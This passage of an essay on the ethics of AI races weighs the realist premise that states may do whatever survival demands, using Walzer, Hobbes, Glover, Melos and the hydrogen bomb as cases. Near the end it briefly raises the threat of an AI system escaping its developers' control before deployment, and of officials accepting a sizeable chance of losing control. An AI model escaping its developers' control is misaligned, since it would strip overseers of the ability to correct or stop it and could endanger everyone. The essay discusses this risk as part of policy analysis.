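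On 30 November 2026, Anthropic slowed down unilaterally. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued. He also said the company would not generally release new frontier models until it had improved its filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new model for its own capabilities research.

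The training delay probably gave the world much less than six weeks of extra time. Other companies could keep training, and Anthropic's researchers could keep collecting ideas to use once the delay ended. Premise 4 predicts this result when one company holds back alone.

Countries have more room to slow down than companies do. Scher and colleagues estimate that the whole United States could pause for about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. *America First*, an openly speculative essay, suggests that the pause could be longer if foreign developers rely on American models, and proposes measuring how much they do.

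Amodei calls a complete halt infeasible and undesirable. He defends unilateral steps mainly because they influence others. He calls this a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a safer practice and its competitors copy it to avoid losing staff and customers. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that these companies soon become more interested in those practices. As evidence, he can cite Anthropic's agreement to outside evaluators in September, since a White House accord on AI later recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

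These are a chief executive's claims about his own company, and using evaluators is a smaller burden than a six-week delay. Competitors have more reason to copy a practice that helps with recruitment than one that puts them behind. Still, Altman said in September that OpenAI was also slowing some of its work, so restraint can spread to a limited extent. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that earlier slowdowns of this kind were a good first step, but that pacing had to be predictable and verifiable. Companies can also end voluntary delays whenever they like. A report described by Fudan University similarly concluded that a pause by a single laboratory achieves little, and that a useful one would need leading laboratories in several countries to stop together, with checks that they had done so.

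One-sided restraint between states has a mixed record too. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests in November 1958 without a treaty. In September 1961 the Soviet Union started again, and the United States resumed underground tests within two weeks. The following month the Soviet Union set off the largest bomb in history. In June 1963, with the two sides deadlocked over inspections, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Khrushchev responded well, and their governments signed the partial treaty eight weeks later.

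Kennedy took little risk, because American aircraft could detect the debris from a Soviet test within days and the United States could have resumed its own tests. Anthropic can restart its training run just as easily, but it cannot see what a Chinese company is training, and it knows little more about what its American competitors are doing.

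## Premise 5: what a state must do to survive, it may do

A government that can't see what its rivals are building may have good reason to fear the worst. Even if its fears are correct and the first four premises are all true, building the weapon could still be wrong, because those premises describe how the world is, and the conclusion is about what a state may do. David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morality move from "is" to "ought" without explaining the step. The Athenian envoys did this when they told the Melians that anyone with Athens' power would act the same way. Even if they were right, a crime doesn't become acceptable because most people in the criminal's position would commit it.

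Showing that a state gains by racing isn't enough to justify racing morally either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum chose to examine the claim that nations should race to AGI if doing so is in their self-interest, because a moral case for racing would have to prove more. For example, it would have to address the possibility that a democracy would abuse a decisive advantage.

### What leaders owe their people

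Realists can appeal to the principle that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If a state can't hold back, it can't sensibly be blamed for building the technology. But holding back is rarely impossible, even when it is dangerous. The American philosopher Michael Walzer, in his 1977 book *Just and Unjust Wars*, observes that we often tell people to risk their own lives rather than kill the innocent, and that we say this knowing they can do it. So the principle doesn't help realists much, though they can still claim that holding back would be too much to ask.

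That claim is more convincing for leaders than for private citizens. Morgenthau argued that a person may choose to see justice done even if the world perishes, but that a government has no right to make this choice for the people in its care. Walzer largely agrees, and writes that leaders may sacrifice themselves to uphold the moral law but "cannot sacrifice their countrymen". Hendrickson's *In Defense of Realism* (1997) objects to critics who treat realists as having no morals. It argues that realists care about the security of the state because it protects citizens and preserves their political community.

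A state's duty to protect its citizens is the strongest moral argument for premise 5, but it has limits. A father may spend everything he owns on medicine for his daughter, but he may not take medicine from another sick child. His duty to his daughter explains why he puts her first, but it gives him no rights over other people's children. And if a state's security matters because it protects citizens, a weapon that might kill those citizens needs a very good justification, even when nobody else is at risk.

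Leaders can also be wrong about what their people want. Churchill said Londoners would vote overwhelmingly against any agreement to stop the bombing of cities. Walzer cites a 1941 poll in which only 45 per cent of people in central London wanted reprisal raids, compared with about three-quarters in some rural areas that German bombers had barely touched.

### Are states like Hobbes's people?

Thomas Hobbes gave premise 5 its best-known philosophical support in *Leviathan* (1651). He imagined people living without a government and argued that where there is no common power there is no law, and so no injustice. Anyone who kept the rules while others broke them would make himself their prey. *State of nature versus states as firms* points out that Hobbes illustrated this condition with the example of kings, who watch each other in the "posture of gladiators". Realists have often reversed the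 comparison, concluding that states are as free of moral rules as the people Hobbes imagined.

In *Political Theory and International Relations*, Beitz (1979) argues that comparing states to people in Hobbes's state of nature misleads us about facts and morals. Hobbes's people are roughly equal, because the weakest can kill the strongest in his sleep, but Melos had no such chance against Athens. Hobbes's people also have nobody to depend on, whereas states depend on each other. American AI companies, for example, rely on chips that a Taiwanese firm makes with Dutch machines. States also keep most of the rules they agree on, such as those on air traffic and post, without a world police force. If states can expect that much cooperation, they can't claim that morality between them has to wait for a world government.

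A realist can answer that the post doesn't stop an invasion, and that nuclear weapons have restored some of Hobbes's equality, since even North Korea could now destroy several American cities. Both points are fair. But Hobbes permitted arming only on a condition that people who cite him tend to leave out. His first law of nature requires people to seek peace as far as they have any hope of getting it, and allows them to use the means of war only when they can't get it. A government that cites Hobbes to justify arming therefore has to look seriously for an agreement first, which Truman's advisers didn't do when they passed over a ban on thermonuclear tests.

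*The Domestic Analogy Revisited* raises a further difficulty. If states really are like Hobbes's people, they should set up a sovereign over themselves. Hobbes never recommended this. He thought kings who were ready for war protected their subjects' livelihoods, which made life among states much less miserable than life among individuals without a government. On this view, the situation of states is not desperate enough to permit any action whatever.

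### Necessary for what?

Walzer begins his book with Melos, in a chapter called *Against "Realism"*. He notes that "necessary", in both Greek and English, can mean either inevitable or indispensable to some purpose. The Athenian envoys at Melos used both meanings but stressed inevitability. Before the vote in the Athenian assembly, nobody could have called the attack inevitable, because the citizens had met to decide whether to order it. Its supporters could only have said that it was indispensable for keeping the empire.

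Walzer finds two weaknesses in that claim. It assumes that Athens had to keep its empire, at least in its existing form, which some Athenians doubted. It also presents a guess as fact, because nobody knew that the empire would fall if Melos stayed free. Supporters of the attack could say only that destroying the island would reduce the risk of revolt, and opponents could reply that it would cause more resentment than fear. Thucydides doesn't record the debate, but Walzer thinks its outcome was no more certain in advance than that of the earlier debate over Mytilene.

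When Truman said "we have no choice" about the hydrogen bomb, he had a decision to make, as the Athenian assembly did, but he spoke as if necessity had settled it, as the envoys did. Most of his advisers on atomic energy had recommended a different choice. If he had said instead that the bomb was indispensable to American safety, he would have had to explain how he knew.

Walzer's distinction doesn't refute premise 5. If a state will be destroyed unless it builds a weapon, the premise applies because the weapon is indispensable. But the distinction means that the state has to prove the weapon is indispensable to its survival. Hegseth's aim of "Military AI Dominance" resembles Athens's pursuit of empire more than survival, and a weapon that is indispensable for dominance may be unnecessary for survival.

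### A weapon built before the emergency

Walzer thinks extreme danger can sometimes justify terrible acts. He calls such a danger a "supreme emergency", a phrase he takes from Churchill, and sets two conditions for it. The danger must be close, and it must be of an "unusual and horrifying kind", such as the enslavement or massacre of a whole people. The prospect of losing a province or paying an indemnity isn't enough.

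Walzer's main example is the British bombing of German cities, which killed about 300,000 people, most of them civilians. Between the fall of France in 1940 and the summer of 1942, Nazi victory looked possible and bombers were Britain's only means of attacking Germany. British crews could not aim well enough at night to hit anything smaller than a city. Walzer thinks, with some hesitation, that such an emergency could override the rights of German civilians. He thinks it could not justify the later raids, which killed most of the victims, because by then Britain had powerful allies and was no longer close to defeat.

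A state that builds a weapon years before any threat can't meet the first condition, but if it waits until the danger is close, it may have no time left to build. This problem is less serious than it looks, because Walzer designed the test for deliberate attacks on innocent people, and building a bomb isn't an attack. Building a weapon should therefore be easier to justify than bombing people, though how much easier depends on how much danger building it creates.

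Elsewhere in the book, Walzer sets conditions for when a state may strike first, and these suit weapons programmes better. The enemy must clearly intend harm, its active preparations must make that intention dangerous, and waiting must greatly increase the risk. An ordinary arms race doesn't qualify. Building a weapon is less drastic than striking first, so a state might not have to meet these conditions in full, but they are still a sensible test. Pakistan, which had just lost a war to a stronger neighbour, had a better case under them in 1972 than the United States has for AI today.

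The answers can also change while the work continues. The scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb feared that Hitler would get one first. German armies occupied most of Europe, so the threat came close to a supreme emergency. By the end of 1944, the Allies had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos that December because his reason for being there no longer applied. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, and the work sped up.

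Racers can find some support in Walzer's chapter on nuclear deterrence. He writes that a country can defend itself against an enemy willing to use the bomb only by threatening to reply in kind. He thinks the threat is immoral, but that nuclear weapons have made supreme emergency "a permanent condition" and that there may be no practical alternative. On this reasoning, a state could perhaps build an irresistible AI weapon to deter a rival that already had one. The reasoning doesn't justify building the weapon first, or seeking more power than deterrence requires. Walzer also says that disarming together would clearly be better.

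Jeremy Waldron's *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* asks whether our enemies could use the doctrine too. If it is a moral principle and not a privilege, they must be able to use it. A Chinese official who sincerely expected an American superintelligence to put China at Washington's mercy could claim the same permission as an American who feared the reverse. If both are entitled to build superintelligence, premise 5 permits the race that makes them afraid.

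### "If we don't build it, someone worse will"

Politicians often defend arms sales to cruel governments by saying somebody else would sell the weapons anyway. Christensen's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* cites the former British foreign secretary Philip Hammond as an example. Christensen replies in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* that such sales often do leave the victims worse off.

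The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of argument in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job otherwise. Glover points out that the same excuse would serve a hired killer or a guard at Belsen, since there will always be applicants. But because he judges acts by their consequences, he has to take seriously the possibility that an act really makes no difference. He advises looking harder at what the difference might be.

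People often overlook harm because it is spread thinly. Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but all the villagers go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is still responsible for a hundredth of the total harm.

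This matters for dangerous technology because another builder usually adds to the risk. Glover's scientist fills a post that someone else would have filled, so the number of weapons scientists stays the same. But when a state or company builds AI, its rival still builds too. Suppose, using invented figures, that five projects each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 9.6 per cent, and a sixth project with the same risk would raise it to about 11.4 per cent.

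| What we do | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| stay out | 9.6% |
| take the place of one of the five | 9.6% |
| join, and nobody else changes | 11.4% |
| join, and everyone hurries, so each project's risk is 3% | 16.7% |
| join, and everyone takes more care, so each project's risk is 1.5% | 8.7% |

In every row, somebody was going to build the technology, yet the danger varies by a factor of nearly two. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, even the 1.8 percentage points we add by joining quietly would mean about 145 million deaths on average. The added risk would be smaller if all the projects shared the same flaw, because they would then tend to fail together. The row in which everyone hurries is an example of what Glover calls a spiral, in which each person who joins gives others a reason to join, as in a run on a currency.

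The last row shows when the claim can excuse a builder. Amodei's "Race to the Top" in effect claims that Anthropic's presence makes other companies more careful. If that effect is large enough, Anthropic was right to join. The excuse also works when a careful builder actually replaces a reckless one. But nearly every builder thinks the alternative is "someone worse." Good intentions aren't evidence of lower risk, so an outsider should ask what the builder does differently and whether it has slowed anyone else down.

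An engineer who joins an AI company is closer to Glover's scientist, because another engineer would probably take the job. Even then, Glover thinks, someone who refuses on principle may influence colleagues and can campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. Rotblat's departure didn't delay the atomic bomb, but he spent the next sixty years working against nuclear weapons, and people listened partly because he had left.

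Glover is equally critical of people who refuse without considering the results. He suspects that some of them keep their own hands clean while others suffer for it. He also warns against deciding what to do by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. A state in a balance of terror might decide to disarm on this basis, and it might be destroyed if no other state did.

### The racer who cites the race

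Some arguments sound worse coming from certain people. In Cohen's example, a kidnapper tells a child's parents to pay the ransom. A police officer could reasonably give them the same advice, but the kidnapper is in no position to, because he created the danger he is citing.

James's *Indicting the Athenians* applies this to Melos. The envoys repeatedly mention the Melians' decision, and they use words for deliberating seven times about the Melians but never about Athens. They treat their own invasion as a law of nature and the Melians' response as a choice. They were also hypocrites, because Athenians had boasted for generations of fighting Persia against similar odds.

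People who say their country must race because a race is under way can make the same mistake. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes journalists who found that President Biden's senior officials, whatever they said in public, privately explained every move as a way to stay ahead of China. It also quotes a critic who says that the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. Katzke and Futerman argue that informed governments would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. If so, each announcement that a race is under way helps to cause one. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) similarly imagines a company that mistreats digital copies of human minds and blames its competitors. If every company reasoned this way, they would create the competition they blamed. The paper concludes that the leading company has a special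 duty not to intensify that competition.

A late entrant can reply that it didn't start the race. Anthropic was founded in 2021, when OpenAI and Google were already competing, and China's leaders can say that American companies set the pace. This reply is good when the entrant joins, but it weakens as the entrant grows, because others begin to cite the entrant as one of their reasons for competing.

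Racers also differ from the kidnapper, who can end the whole problem by letting the child go, whereas a racer who stops may only fall behind. The objection is therefore strongest against those who could do most to slow everyone down, currently the American government and the leading companies. It discredits the speaker but doesn't settle what the country should do, since citizens may need protection from a danger that their own government helped to create. But such a government should do more than warn its rivals that they leave it no choice. It should tell them what would make it stop, and be prepared to stop on those terms.

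### Justified or only excused

Justifying an act means showing that it was right, or at least permissible. Excusing it means accepting that it was wrong but arguing that the person deserves little or no blame, perhaps because of fear or false information. The case for the hydrogen bomb may excuse the crash programme to build it without justifying it. If York was right that the United States could have safely waited, the programme was a mistake, but Truman's advisers had real grounds for fear and couldn't have known what York knew in 1975.

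An excuse applies to particular people in a particular situation. It doesn't pass to a later government with better information, and the excused party still owes something to those it harmed. An excuse also makes a poor policy, because a driver may be excused for swerving in panic but can't plan to panic. Leaders who announce in advance that they will have no choice are asking to be excused while they still have time to do something else.

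How much a builder has to justify also depends on how far it goes. A physicist who studies fission does less than an engineer who builds a bomb, and a government that keeps bombs to deter an attack does less than one that drops them. The danger usually grows with each step, so research usually needs the least defence. But a technology can also do harm before anyone decides to use it. The anthrax that killed people in Sverdlovsk leaked from a production plant, and an AI system might escape its developers' control before they deployed it. If that can happen, the developers can't put off justifying the system until someone decides to use it.

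Using a machine to carry out an attack doesn't relieve people of responsibility for it either. Walzer imagines a computer that answers any nuclear attack by launching missiles automatically. No one would decide anything after the first attack, but he holds the people who designed or ordered the program responsible for the second, because they planned it. The same is true of an autonomous weapon, although its designers and commanders decide earlier than a soldier would and know less about whom it will kill.

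### People with no say

Someone may fight an attacker in self-defence, but not by firing into a crowd. Most of us accept some risk to bystanders. We let ambulances speed, for example, although they occasionally kill pedestrians. But that risk is small, and any pedestrian may need an ambulance one day. The balance of risk and benefit is much worse for bystanders to a race for a technology that could kill everyone.

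In the winter of 1939–40, Germany was importing Swedish iron ore through the waters of neutral Norway. Churchill wanted to mine those waters, and Britain did so on 8 April 1940. Germany invaded Norway the next day. In Walzer's account, Germany was responding more to months of British planning, which its agents had noticed, than to the mines. Britain could not defend Norway, which it had exposed to attack, and Germany kept its ore supply. Walzer thinks Churchill acted too soon, before there was a supreme emergency, and that the Norwegians had done nothing to lose their rights.

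A weapon can harm outsiders even if nobody uses it in war. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini, in the Marshall Islands. The explosion was 15 megatons, two and a half times as large as the designers had predicted. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew later died. The islanders petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests, but the United States, which governed the islands as a UN trust territory, kept testing there until 1958.

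Superintelligence could put everyone alive in the islanders' position. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials who can't bear to fall behind might accept a 10 per cent or greater chance of losing control. Walzer gives nations special rights in an emergency, but he admits that he can't fully explain why a nation may do what a person may not. His best answer is that a world in which whole peoples are enslaved or massacred would be unbearable. That might allow a nation to do terrible things to survive, but hardly to risk the survival of all the others.

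A builder can answer that outsiders would suffer too if a crueller power won. This may be true, and some American allies would probably accept it as a reason, but the builder must then show that its project lowers the outsiders' total risk as well as its own. A Brazilian would lose as much as an American if the technology escaped control, but would gain much less from an American victory. They could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether the United States should build the technology.
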